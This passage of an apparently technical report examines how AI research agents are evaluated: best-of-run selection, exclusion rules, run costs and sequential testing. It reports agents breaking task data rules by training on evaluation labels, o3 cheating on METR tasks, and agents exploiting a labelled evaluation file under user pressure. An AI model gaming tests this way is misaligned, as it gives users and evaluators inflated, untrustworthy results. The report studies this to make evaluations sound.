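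Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best-scoring one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

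If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only because of noise in the votes, the best would score about 2.0 standard errors above its true value (own calculation). In practice, versions differ in quality, so private testing also helps a company find a better model. Singh and colleagues accept private testing because it lets the site's users try models that are still in development and keeps those models anonymous until their release. But they want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. This limit would only reduce the advantage, since the best of three equally good versions would still score 0.85 standard errors above its true value on average. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the investigation.

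A developer of research agents could also try several scaffolds, prompts or repeated runs and report only the best result. If the developer runs ten scaffolds once each and publishes the highest score, that score reflects both the scaffold's quality and the luck of the run. New runs of the chosen scaffold would show how much of the score was due to luck.

Mathematics has the clearest examples of unreported attempts in research, because a solved problem attracts attention and a failed attempt usually doesn't. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the mathematician Terence Tao made this criticism in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate.

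OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten solved mathematics problems shows the difficulty. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a figure of about $2,000 in tokens for finding the ten solutions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success. His remark is consistent with ten solutions from twelve problems or from five hundred, which would be very different results. The $2,000 covers only the solved problems, so the whole search may have cost far more.

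A later release included the approximate number of problems attempted. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts after asking a model to attempt about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The success rate would be about 18 percent if every manuscript solved a separate problem and about 9 percent if every family did (own calculation). OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts, which hardly changes either figure.

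In early 2026, a public database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a success rate of one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A reader who had seen only the successful proofs could not have known that the rate was so low. The rate can't be compared with OpenAI's later results because the models and problems differ too much.

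Adamczewski and Bloom avoid selective reporting by fixing the list of problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Each of five models then worked on all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. A proof counted only if the program Lean could check it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

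Astra reportedly solved five of the problems across all attempts, including those outside this run. Those attempts cost more than $220,000, or roughly $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, for the fixed-budget run (own calculation). A comparison of models with the same budget should use the two problems solved in the fixed-budget run. The five solutions show what Astra can do with more attempts, but comparing them with another model's zero would be fair only if that model had been given as many attempts and as much money.

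Counting a problem as solved if any run solves it can raise the score noticeably, even with only two runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 difficult problems in each of two runs, one through the web app. Together, the runs solved eight different problems, so the score rises from 13 percent for either run alone to 17 percent for both combined.

### Why the top score is so often invalid

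In the main flight experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found two kinds of violation. Five runs trained their program on the labelled flights meant only for evaluation and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were predicting, so each flight's prediction depended on the other flights. They scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036.

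The hidden test did not expose the first kind of violation, training on the evaluation flights. No agent saw the hidden flights, but the evaluation flights came from the same year, so training on them may have made the program better at predicting the hidden ones. The score was accurate, but the agent reached it using data that the other runs were not allowed to use.

Choosing runs by score favours those that broke the rules in ways that raised their score. Such runs can be rare overall and still make up most of the best results. About 3 percent of all runs broke the rules, but four of the 52 runs that used the Hermes scaffold with GLM-5.3 Flash trained on the evaluation flights, and these four outscored every permitted run in the experiment. If a team ran this agent ten times and chose by score alone, it would pick a program from a rule-breaking run at least 55 percent of the time (own calculation).

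Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite two other examples of the same problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's model o3 on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put o3's score well above expert performance. Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents with access to a labelled public evaluation file while a user kept demanding a higher score. They found 403 runs that exploited the file. Stronger models did so more often, but an explicit instruction not to use the labels mostly stopped it.

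The evaluator should reject invalid runs before ranking the rest. Making violations impossible is safer still, for example by keeping the evaluation labels behind a program that returns only a score.

### How exclusions change the result

Discarding runs is a form of selection. An evaluator who inspects only the runs with surprisingly high scores, or only a competitor's runs, can change the result without inventing any data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every delivered program with the same two automatic tests, read the code behind every warning and published the reasons for their decisions.

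Reading the code mattered because seven of the warnings did not lead to exclusion. In one borderline case, an agent had used the evaluation flights, without their labels, to decide how much weight to give each training flight. That run ranked 38th among the agent's 50 permitted runs, so keeping it barely affected the results. A simpler test that rejected runs with a large gap between their evaluation and hidden scores would have excluded two permitted runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels.

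Excluding runs affects averages less than it affects the best score, but it can still change a close ranking. Removing the ten rule-breaking runs narrows the spread between the six agents' means only slightly, from 0.0098 to 0.0095. On GLM-5.3 Flash, however, Hermes leads OpenCode by 0.7427 to 0.7417 across all runs, while OpenCode leads by 0.7400 to 0.7379 once the rule-breaking runs are removed. Neither gap is large enough to show which agent is better, but the two agents would switch places in a table that listed only the means.

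When results are pass or fail, how an evaluator scores cheating can matter more than several extra runs. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in four of ten runs, fails in four and reaches a passing score by cheating in two. Its success rate is 60 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if the evaluator drops those two runs and 40 percent if they count as failures. The 40 percent figure is the relevant one for a user who would reject a dishonest result. Dropping the runs assumes that without cheating the agent would have succeeded as often as it did in the others, which may be too generous if it cheated because the honest approach wasn't working.

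In TasteVal, an automatic auditor examines every submission, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirm its findings by hand. If the submission that would have set a run's score is invalid, they use the valid submission with the best validation score from that run. If the run has no valid submission, it receives the score of the deliberately weak baseline. Every run therefore stays in the average, and none benefits from a violation. None of the final submissions from the four best models in the main comparison was flagged, compared with 10 percent of those from Kimi K2.5.

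Evaluators also need a rule for runs that fail without any cheating. An agent that crashes has failed from the user's point of view, but a power cut in the evaluator's building is not evidence about the agent. Refusals are harder to classify. Jaffe and Sherburn treat refused tasks as missing data, which suits a measure of research skill, but someone who needed those tasks done would count them as failures.

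### When only one side gets its best run

Selecting the best run distorts a comparison most when it is done for only one side. In TasteVal this favors the humans, although developers are more often suspected of favoring their own agents. The expert baseline is the best attempt on each task, while a model's score is its average over six runs. The 24 experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task.

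If attempts by different experts vary by 0.6 in log units, as assumed earlier for runs by one model, the best of three attempts would be about 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the average one, and the best of two about 1.4 times (own calculations). Measured against the average expert instead of the best of three, Claude Opus 4.8's multiplier would rise from 0.84x to about 1.4x. The real correction could be larger, because experts differ in skill as well as luck.

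Jaffe and Sherburn don't say why they used the best human attempt, but the choice is consistent with their other efforts to make the baseline strong, such as paying the experts to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. A strong baseline also makes a claim that models have overtaken people more convincing. Claude Opus 5.5's 2.30x is impressive partly because only the humans benefited from having their best attempt selected.

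The choice of human baseline has little effect on comparisons between models, because a stronger baseline lowers all their multipliers on a task by roughly the same factor. The newest models are also compared with a second selected reference, which uses the least compute that any run of Claude Opus 5.0 needed to reach each score. Converting the results into expert units largely cancels the advantage this selection gives the reference, because the conversion compares other models with the same reference.

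A fair comparison could instead average both sides or take the best of an equal number of attempts from each. Averaging shows how the model compares with a typical expert from the group. Taking the best of three shows what a manager would get by keeping the best result from three experts or three model runs. With only two or three experts per task, the human figure would be imprecise either way.

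### When the best run is the right evidence

Reporting only the best run is reasonable when the result is a discovery, as it is elsewhere in science. A drug that works is valuable however many candidates the laboratory discarded. Likewise, if Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the original problem, the theorem is proved, whether the agent needed one attempt or a thousand.

A single genuine success is also enough to show that an agent is capable of something. An evaluator who wants to know how far an agent can get should make many runs and look at the best ones, since the average would hide them.

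A discovery doesn't show that the agent behind it is better than its predecessors. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof is valid, but The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the success could be due to a wide search or an unusually easy problem, and that only a test of earlier models could rule this out. A mathematician had reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public.

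An estimate of an agent's capability ceiling also depends on the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with ten runs and 2.51 with a hundred (own calculation). The best observed score is therefore only a lower limit on what the agent can reach. To compare the ceilings of two agents, an evaluator has to give both the same number of runs and the same budget per run.

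A high score is weaker evidence than a proof. It may be due to scoring noise or a forbidden shortcut, so someone has to inspect the winning result and test it on new data before calling it a discovery.

### What a report has to state

A reader can judge a best result only with a full account of the runs behind it. The table lists what that account should include, using the 156 runs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made with GLM-5.3 as an example. The number of rule-breaking runs and the total cost are our own calculations from their figures.

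| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs started | 156, or 52 for each of three agents |
| Runs finished and scored | 152 |
| Runs discarded, and why | 4 delivered programs that failed during scoring; 8 broke the data rules |
| Selection rule | reject invalid runs, then keep the best of three by evaluation score |
| When the evaluator fixed the rule | after scoring the runs |
| All scores | public, with the code of every delivered program |
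| Total cost | about $1,480 at list prices, without cache discounts or reasoning tokens |

It matters when the selection rule was chosen, because an evaluator who has seen the scores can pick the rule that gives the most attractive result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call their own best-of-k analysis retrospective for this reason. Timing matters in the same way for exclusion rules, including what counts as a crash, a refusal or a violation.

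"Runs started" has to include pilot runs and abandoned versions if any of them could have become the published result. Otherwise a developer could make twenty attempts, call nineteen of them tests and report one run. The developer can leave out runs that served only to check the equipment if it decided to do so before seeing their scores.

The reported cost should cover every run from which the best was chosen, including failures. If each of ten runs cost $300, the best result cost $3,000. A developer who can't publish every score can at least give the number of runs, their mean and their standard deviation. In the invented example, a reader given "best of five, mean 50, standard deviation 8" could see that a score of 60 is close to the 59 expected from selection alone (own calculation).

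## What does an adequate measurement cost?

Comparing two agents with 21 runs each costs about $210 on the flight task and about $496,000 if every run is a four-day training campaign on 32 graphics processors (own calculations). The statistics are the same in both cases, but the average training run costs more than two thousand times as much. On TasteVal, showing that one model directs experiments 1.38 times as efficiently as another would cost about $88,000 in runs alone.

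### What one run costs

An evaluator pays for the models' input and output tokens, processor time, grading, and the work of any people the models are compared with. The evaluator also has to wait for the runs to finish, which matters when new models appear every few weeks.

A TasteVal run with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, according to Jaffe and Sherburn. This covers tokens for every model in the run and an H100 at $2.50 an hour. If the H100 is billed for the full 40-hour budget, it costs $100, which leaves $182 for tokens (own calculation). Isolating prioritization from execution accounts for part of the token cost. With Claude Opus 4.8, tokens cost $190 per run when one copy of the model directed another, but $101 when a single agent did everything.

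GPU time is the largest cost when agents train larger models. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with an eight-GPU machine, work as a team for 104 hours to turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions. The experiments took 3,086 GPU hours, or about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour. The agents' tokens cost $1,074, or 9 percent of the roughly $11,800 total. That is about $270 of tokens per agent (own calculation), not much more than in a TasteVal run, so most of the difference in cost between the two comes from GPU time.

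The gap between GPU and token costs can be even greater. In *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to recommend which of nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, a team should adopt. In one run, it used about $2 of tokens and held four GPUs for 19 hours. That GPU time would cost about $520 at cloud prices, but the researchers did not pay this because they simulated the GPUs by replaying recorded training jobs at their original speed.

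Runs can also cost much less than their budgets allow. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce one result from each. The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, an average of $12.21 each, and GPU time made up 78 percent of the bill. The agents used only 1,888 of their 10,208 allotted GPU hours, so an evaluator who budgeted for all of them would have overestimated the GPU bill more than fivefold (own calculation).

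The table shows what each published price includes.

| Run | Price | What the price includes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka) | $0.45 to $10.67, depending on the agent | tokens at list prices, without cache discounts or reasoning tokens | at most about 2.5 hours on average for the smaller models (own calculation) |
| Reproducing a paper (Salunkhe and colleagues) | $12.21 | tokens, and the GPU time used at $2 an hour | not reported |
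| Inventing a method in ResearchGym (Garikaparthi and colleagues) | $10 to $20 | budget for model use only | 12 to 24 hours |
| TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | $282 | tokens of all agents, and GPU time at $2.50 an hour | median of 48 hours across all models |
| Choosing an optimizer (Pakhomov and colleagues) | about $522 | $2 of tokens, and a notional price for simulated GPUs | 19 hours |
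| TasteVal, human expert (Jaffe and Sherburn) | $9,123 | salary at $119 an hour, the Coder's tokens and GPU time | median of 67 hours of work |
| Training campaign (Zhou and colleagues) | about $11,800 | tokens of four agents, and GPU time at $3.49 an hour | 104 hours |

ResearchGym's fifteen main runs would cost $150 to $300 in model use and take 180 to 360 GPU hours at these limits (own calculation). Garikaparthi and colleagues also compare the budgets of other benchmarks. They list many below $10, but about $123 for RE-Bench and $466 for PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers without the original code.

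Published costs often leave out part of the grading. Salunkhe and colleagues count the agents' tokens and GPU time, but not the language model that audited every run or the three people who graded the same runs as a check. When Jaffe and Sherburn list the costs they count, they don't mention TasteVal's automatic auditor, which is based on Claude Opus 5.5 and may take up to 100 steps per run. Grading during a run can be expensive too. In Athanor, evaluating intermediate models took 22 percent of the available GPU hours, worth about $2,500, which is more than twice the cost of the agents' tokens (own calculation).

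Human baselines are the largest expense in TasteVal. The 24 expert attempts cost $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total, which is sixteen times the cost of evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 six times on all eight tasks (own calculation). But the evaluator pays for this baseline only once and can use it for every later model.

### Why the same job has different prices

Agents that use the same model for the same task can differ widely in cost. On the flight task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran DeepSeek V4 Flash three times in each of six scaffolds. A run cost $0.08 on average with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, about 23 times as much.

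Most of that gap came from prompt caching. An agent sends its model a request at every step, and each request usually repeats the instructions and earlier work with a little new text at the end. A provider can store its calculations for the repeated part and charge less for those tokens. The discount applies only if the beginning of the request is unchanged, so a scaffold that rewrites or summarizes the earlier work may lose it.

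The provider served 97 to 98 percent of pi's input from the cache, but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. Claude Code's requests grew to 164,044 tokens, but the cache never supplied more than 17,024 tokens of a request. If the cache had supplied the same share as for pi, a Claude Code run would have cost $0.20. By this estimate, caching accounts for a factor of about 9 in the cost gap, and Claude Code's higher token count accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

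With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the same provider, Claude Code read 96 to 97 percent of its input from the cache. The poor caching therefore arose from a particular combination of scaffold, model and provider, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not establish its cause. An evaluator who relied on a price measured with a different model could badly misjudge the cost of a study. In Jaffe and Sherburn's preliminary tests, a small change to TasteVal's scaffold improved caching and cut the Researcher's token costs about fivefold without affecting its measured performance.

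GPU prices also vary. Salunkhe and colleagues assume $2 per GPU hour and Zhou and colleagues assume $3.49, while the $520 in ComputeWise works out to about $6.84 per GPU hour (own calculation). At these three prices, the Athanor campaign would cost about $7,200, $11,800 or $22,200 (own calculations).

An agent can also waste GPU time. Pakhomov and colleagues found that eight models spent only 52 percent of their GPU time on work the answer required and 22 percent on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the remaining 26 percent. In the optimizer example, the agent could have ruled out eight of the nine candidates within half an hour of training, but it trained them all to the end. A careful schedule would have taken four hours instead of 19. Such waste makes every repeated run more expensive, and comparisons of agents should include its cost because some agents waste more than others.

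### From one run to a whole study

The next table multiplies these prices by the run counts derived in earlier sections. All totals are own calculations.

| Study | Runs | Cost of the runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models on the flight task, 21 runs each | 42 | about $210 | none |
| One model on TasteVal's eight tasks, six runs per task | 48 | about $13,500 | up to 1,920 |
| Two models, true ratio of 1.38, 26 tasks | 312 | about $88,000 | up to 12,480 |
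| Two models, true ratio of 1.2, 80 tasks | 960 | about $271,000 | up to 38,400 |
| Two agents in training campaigns, 21 each | 42 | about $496,000 | about 130,000 |

The $13,500 figure is based on the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and assumes that the tasks and human baseline already exist. It pays for an estimate for one model, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval may be nearly four times the lower end, as it is for Claude Opus 5.5.

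The $88,000 estimate also assumes that both models cost $282 per run, that the true ratio is 1.38, and that the gap between the models varies from task to task as much as it did when Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments. Correcting for small samples adds two tasks and raises the total to about $95,000. Repeating the thinking experiment on 26 tasks would cost about $103,000, because the version that thought more cost 42 percent more per run than Claude Opus 5.5 (own calculations).

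None of these totals includes building the tasks. If each task takes 30 hours to build at the experts' hourly pay, it costs about $3,600, slightly more than the twelve runs that two models would make on it. Building 26 tasks would add about $93,000. Two expert attempts per task would add $474,000 and bring the whole study to about $655,000 (own calculations). The expert attempts are needed only to compare the models with people, so a team that only wants to compare two models can skip them.

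The $496,000 estimate for training campaigns is the least well supported. It assumes 21 runs per agent, a number taken from the flight task, where two models differed by 0.87 run-to-run standard deviations. Zhou and colleagues ran one training campaign, so nobody knows how much such campaigns vary. If the difference were half as large relative to the standard deviation, the study would need four times as many campaigns and cost about $2 million. The total also depends on the GPU price, and with 21 campaigns per agent it would be about $304,000 at $2 per GPU hour and about $930,000 at $6.84 (own calculations).

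Elapsed time can also make such a study impractical. On one set of four machines, 42 campaigns of 104 hours each would take 182 days. Running them all at once would take less than five days but require 1,344 GPUs (own calculations).

### Who can pay

Broad evaluations are affordable when each run is short. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. The tasks covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The same money would buy either 142 TasteVal runs with Claude Opus 5.5, which is not quite enough for three models on eight tasks, or three campaigns like Athanor's (own calculations).

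Cost already limits which agents university researchers can evaluate. Salunkhe and colleagues, who used a supercomputer supported by the US National Science Foundation, ran each agent once per paper and omitted Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. They left repeated runs and closed frontier models to "groups with access to them". Six runs per paper with the same four agents would cost about $29,000 at the study's average price (own calculation), and the leading closed models would probably cost more.

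Other researchers found ways to avoid the full cost or had someone else to pay it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used flat-rate subscriptions, so their cost figures are calculated from list prices rather than from what they paid. The subscription quota stopped their tests of one model after eight runs. Pakhomov and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company Salesforce, simulated their GPUs because hundreds of runs on real ones would have been too expensive. The funder Coefficient Giving paid for TasteVal, and several of the Athanor researchers work at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

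Few organizations outside the large AI companies could easily spend half a million dollars to compare two agents. Those companies develop or sell the agents, so they have an interest in the result. Independent evaluators who can afford only a few runs may not be able to check a developer's claim, even if the developer publishes the task and the scoring method.

### More tasks or newer models?

At TasteVal's prices, money is often better spent on new tasks than on repeated runs. Suppose a team has compared two models on eight tasks, with six runs per model on each task. Doubling the runs would cost about $27,000 and, with the variation assumed earlier, reduce the standard error from 0.215 to 0.197. For about the same money, the team could build four more tasks and run both models six times on each, which would reduce the standard error to 0.176 (own calculations). This assumes that the new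 tasks don't need human attempts. Two expert attempts would make each new task more than three times as expensive, and the money would then be better spent on more runs (own calculation).

Tasks also stay useful longer than runs. Because TasteVal's tasks are secret and its reference runs are fixed, Jaffe and Sherburn can add new models without changing the old scores. Additional runs of a model lose most of their practical value once its developers replace it.

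The case for testing newer models is also strong. For the $88,000 that a comparison on 26 tasks would cost, Jaffe and Sherburn could evaluate six more models on their existing tasks (own calculation). Their clearest result, that the leading models have improved faster since December 2025, came from testing many models. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will grow about fourfold during the 182 days that 42 consecutive training campaigns would take (own calculation). The agents tested would then be outdated by the time the study reached a firm conclusion.

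But a buyer can't use a trend across many models to choose between two current ones, and an evaluator can't learn by testing more models whether a change to a scaffold helped. Spreading the budget too thinly leaves such questions unanswered. A better compromise is to test many models a few times each and save the larger study for the comparison that a decision depends on.

### The cost of a wrong decision

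Whether a measurement is worth its price depends on what a mistake would cost. On the flight task, the larger model, GLM-5.3, costs about $8.85 more per run than GLM-5.3 Flash, averaged over three scaffolds. A team that makes a thousand runs a year would pay $8,850 more for GLM-5.3, so it makes sense to spend $210 to find out whether it is better. On the 2007 flights, where GLM-5.3's advantage was smaller and a comparison needs 82 runs of each model, the comparison would cost about $830 (own calculations).

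The value of a better score is harder to calculate. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn against converting a gap in AUC directly into money, and give an example using two of their delivered programs, which scored 0.7695 and 0.7471. They imagine a team that receives a million cases a month, one percent of them positive, and loses $100 for every missed case and $10 for every false alarm. If the team can review 100,000 cases, the program with the higher score saves it $27,665 a month. If it can review only 5,000, that program costs it $4,501 more, because it is worse at picking out the few most suspicious cases. More runs would have made the AUC estimate more precise without revealing this, so an evaluator should check that the score suits the decision before paying for more runs.

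The cost of choosing the worse agent grows with a research team's budget for experiments. Suppose a team plans to spend $5 million on experiments, and one of two agents has 1.38 times the compute multiplier of the other. The better agent could reach the same results for about $3.6 million, so choosing the worse one would waste about $1.4 million. Choosing at random would waste half of that on average, or $690,000. The 26-task study would cost $181,000, including building the tasks, and would almost always identify the better agent. With a budget of $500,000, a random choice would waste only $69,000 on average, which is less than the study would cost (own calculations).

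A team that only needs to pick the better agent could spend less. Picking correctly 95 percent of the time takes about nine tasks instead of 26, which lowers the cost of runs to roughly $30,000 (own calculation). All these figures assume that an advantage measured on TasteVal's small, clearly scored tasks carries over to the team's own research.

A wrong measurement can also mislead people who never use the agent. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI will advance once it can do AI research itself. Under their assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, which they call a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The date moves because they estimate that research taste improves faster. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general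 ability, compared with about 8 points in the forecasters' own settings.

The new estimate is 4.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 that includes the forecasters' original value of 8. If the estimate stayed the same and its precision improved with the square root of the number of tasks, about three more tasks would exclude 8. Running the 17 models in the trend six times on each new task would cost about $86,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's price. Building the tasks and paying two experts to attempt each one would bring the total to about $152,000 (own calculations).

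## How can fewer or cheaper runs give the same certainty?

Comparing agents on the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty without adding runs. An evaluator can go further by keeping more of the information in each score, stopping once the result is clear, shortening or simulating the runs, or pooling data from several tasks and models. Except for keeping the full score, these methods need extra assumptions or answer a narrower question than a full comparison would.

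### Keeping the full score

Converting a numerical score to a pass or a fail discards information. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is the median. If one agent's mean is higher by a small fraction d of a standard deviation, its pass rate is higher by about 0.40d, because the bell curve has a height of about 0.40 at its centre. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the gap shrinks from d to about 0.80d standard deviations. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so pass-or-fail scoring needs about 1/0.80² times as many runs (π/2 before rounding), or 57 percent more.

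In the flight experiment, detecting the larger model's advantage takes about 21 runs of each model with the full score. It would take about 33 if each run were only marked pass or fail, with the smaller model's median as the pass mark. If only one run in ten passed, the evaluator would need 2.9 times as many runs as with the full score (own calculations). Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem in TasteVal by accepting only tasks with a continuous score.

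Scores with two peaks are an exception. In the invented example where agents choose between a good and a poor direction, a pass mark between the peaks captures the choice and discards the later noise. Detecting a difference in how often agents choose well then takes about 90 runs per agent instead of 100 (own calculation). But the same pass mark would almost completely hide an improvement in how well an agent carries out its chosen direction.

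*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) aims to get even more information from each run. It converts the record of a run, including the tools the agent used and the structure of its output, into a list of numbers and tests whether the typical list has changed. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86 percent of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail testing detected none. A change in behaviour may be an improvement, a decline or neither, so the method is better suited to checking an agent after an update than to ranking two agents.

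### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An evaluator who has planned 24 runs of each agent may want to test the results after 12, stop if the difference is significant and otherwise continue. If the agents are equally good, doing this with an ordinary test raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 8.3 percent (own calculation), because either of the two tests can give a false alarm. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at the data raised the rate to 16.5 percent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school experiment with 100 looks, and 37.6 percent of studies without a real effect reported one.

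The same problem arises when an evaluator finishes a study just short of significance and then adds a few runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares robot control programs, warns that extending a fixed-size test this way can amount to unintended p-hacking, or testing until something looks significant.

### Tests that allow early stopping

A group sequential test fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. With two looks, the difference must exceed 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. Suppose the evaluator of the two flight models looks after 12 and 24 runs of each. If the larger model's advantage is as large as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured, the study stops at the first look about half the time and needs 18 runs per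 model on average. If the models are equally good, it usually needs all 24 (own calculations).

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied group sequential testing to results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once the 95 percent interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80 percent of the evaluation cost. Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise result, since a fixed sample of the same size would give a similar interval. The method also assumes independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic. The paper added 100 examples at a time, about twice the 48 runs that TasteVal uses for a whole model. With only a dozen runs, the threshold would need a correction for small samples.

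Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) lets an evaluator stop after any pair of runs. The evaluator first chooses the gap between the agents that matters. After each pair, they calculate how much more likely the results would be with that gap than with no gap, and stop when this ratio is high enough or low enough. The test can also end early when the agents are equally good. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs with a fixed sample size and roughly half as many with Wald's test. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, the reported saving was 78 percent, but those runs were short and cost about three cents each (own calculation).

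Always-valid tests, also called anytime-valid tests, allow any number of looks without a planned maximum. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies one to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The test works like a bet:

1. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives the old and new versions the same problem.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the stake stays the same.
3. If only the new version succeeds, the stake grows by half. If only the old version succeeds, it shrinks by half.
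4. The evaluator accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20.

If the new version is no better, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks the results. Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20, as are ten wins with one loss (own calculation).

In ZayxShawn's experiments, small language models solved school mathematics problems. One of the proposed changes was a real improvement and the rest were mostly noise. An agent that accepted every change with a higher score accepted 3 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of these brought no improvement on fresh problems. With the betting test, the agent accepted only the real improvement and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. The 5 percent limit on the chance of accepting a useless change applies to each decision separately, so an agent that tests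 100 useless changes could still accept about five (own calculation).

The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the two flight models. The fixed, group sequential and Wald tests assume a known spread and have about the same error rates. The betting test pairs one run from each model and bets on which scores higher. All numbers are this report's own calculations.

| Test | Average runs per model if the measured gap is real | Average if the models are equal | Most runs per model |
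|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Group sequential, two looks | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Wald's test | 14 | 9 | no limit |
| Betting on the higher score | 32 | usually continues until the budget runs out | set by the budget |

The betting test needs more runs partly because it ignores how far apart two scores are, and partly because it has to remain valid at every possible stopping point. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* found a similar disadvantage in its school simulation. By the time each group had 400 pupils, an always-valid test had detected the effect in 48 percent of studies, whereas a fixed test planned for that size would have detected it in about 81 percent. Always-valid tests are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance how many runs there will be. Developers of language models face this situation when they check updates, and *Optimal Labelling Designs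 for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) develops this application for answers graded by people.

An evaluator can also stop adding runs when the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is safer than waiting for a significant difference, because the width hardly depends on which agent is ahead. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends this approach, using a statistical method that handles both graded and pass-or-fail results. But it also recommends declaring a difference only when the two agents' intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise results, that rule requires about two thirds more runs than an ordinary test with the same power (own calculation).

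Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gap even when the stopping rule is valid, because a study stops early when the observed gap happens to be large. In the two-look design, studies that stop after 12 runs would overestimate the gap by almost 40 percent on average (own calculation).

Sequential testing also takes longer when each run lasts days, because the evaluator has to wait for one set of results before deciding whether to start the next. With enough processors, all the runs of a TasteVal study with a fixed number of runs could finish within the five-day limit. Fourteen pairs of 48-hour runs, one pair at a time, would take about a month (own calculation). Checking the results once, halfway through, is a more practical compromise.

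### Shorter runs

Cutting every run short saves money if the early results predict the later ones. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by recalculating TasteVal's multipliers without anything that happened after a given number of GPU hours. The model ranking after 5 hours had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking after the full 40. From 10 hours on, the correlation was at least 0.97, and from 30 hours on it was 1.0.

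These high correlations are weak evidence that models with similar multipliers are ranked correctly. The 17 models in the ranking date from 2023 to 2026, and their multipliers range from 0.03x to 2.30x, so even a crude test would put most of them in the right order. If eight separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, the correlation would still be 0.98 (own calculation). Between 10 and 40 hours, Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier varied from 2.0x to 2.4x and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.6x to 2.0x. These shifts are large compared with the gap between the two models.

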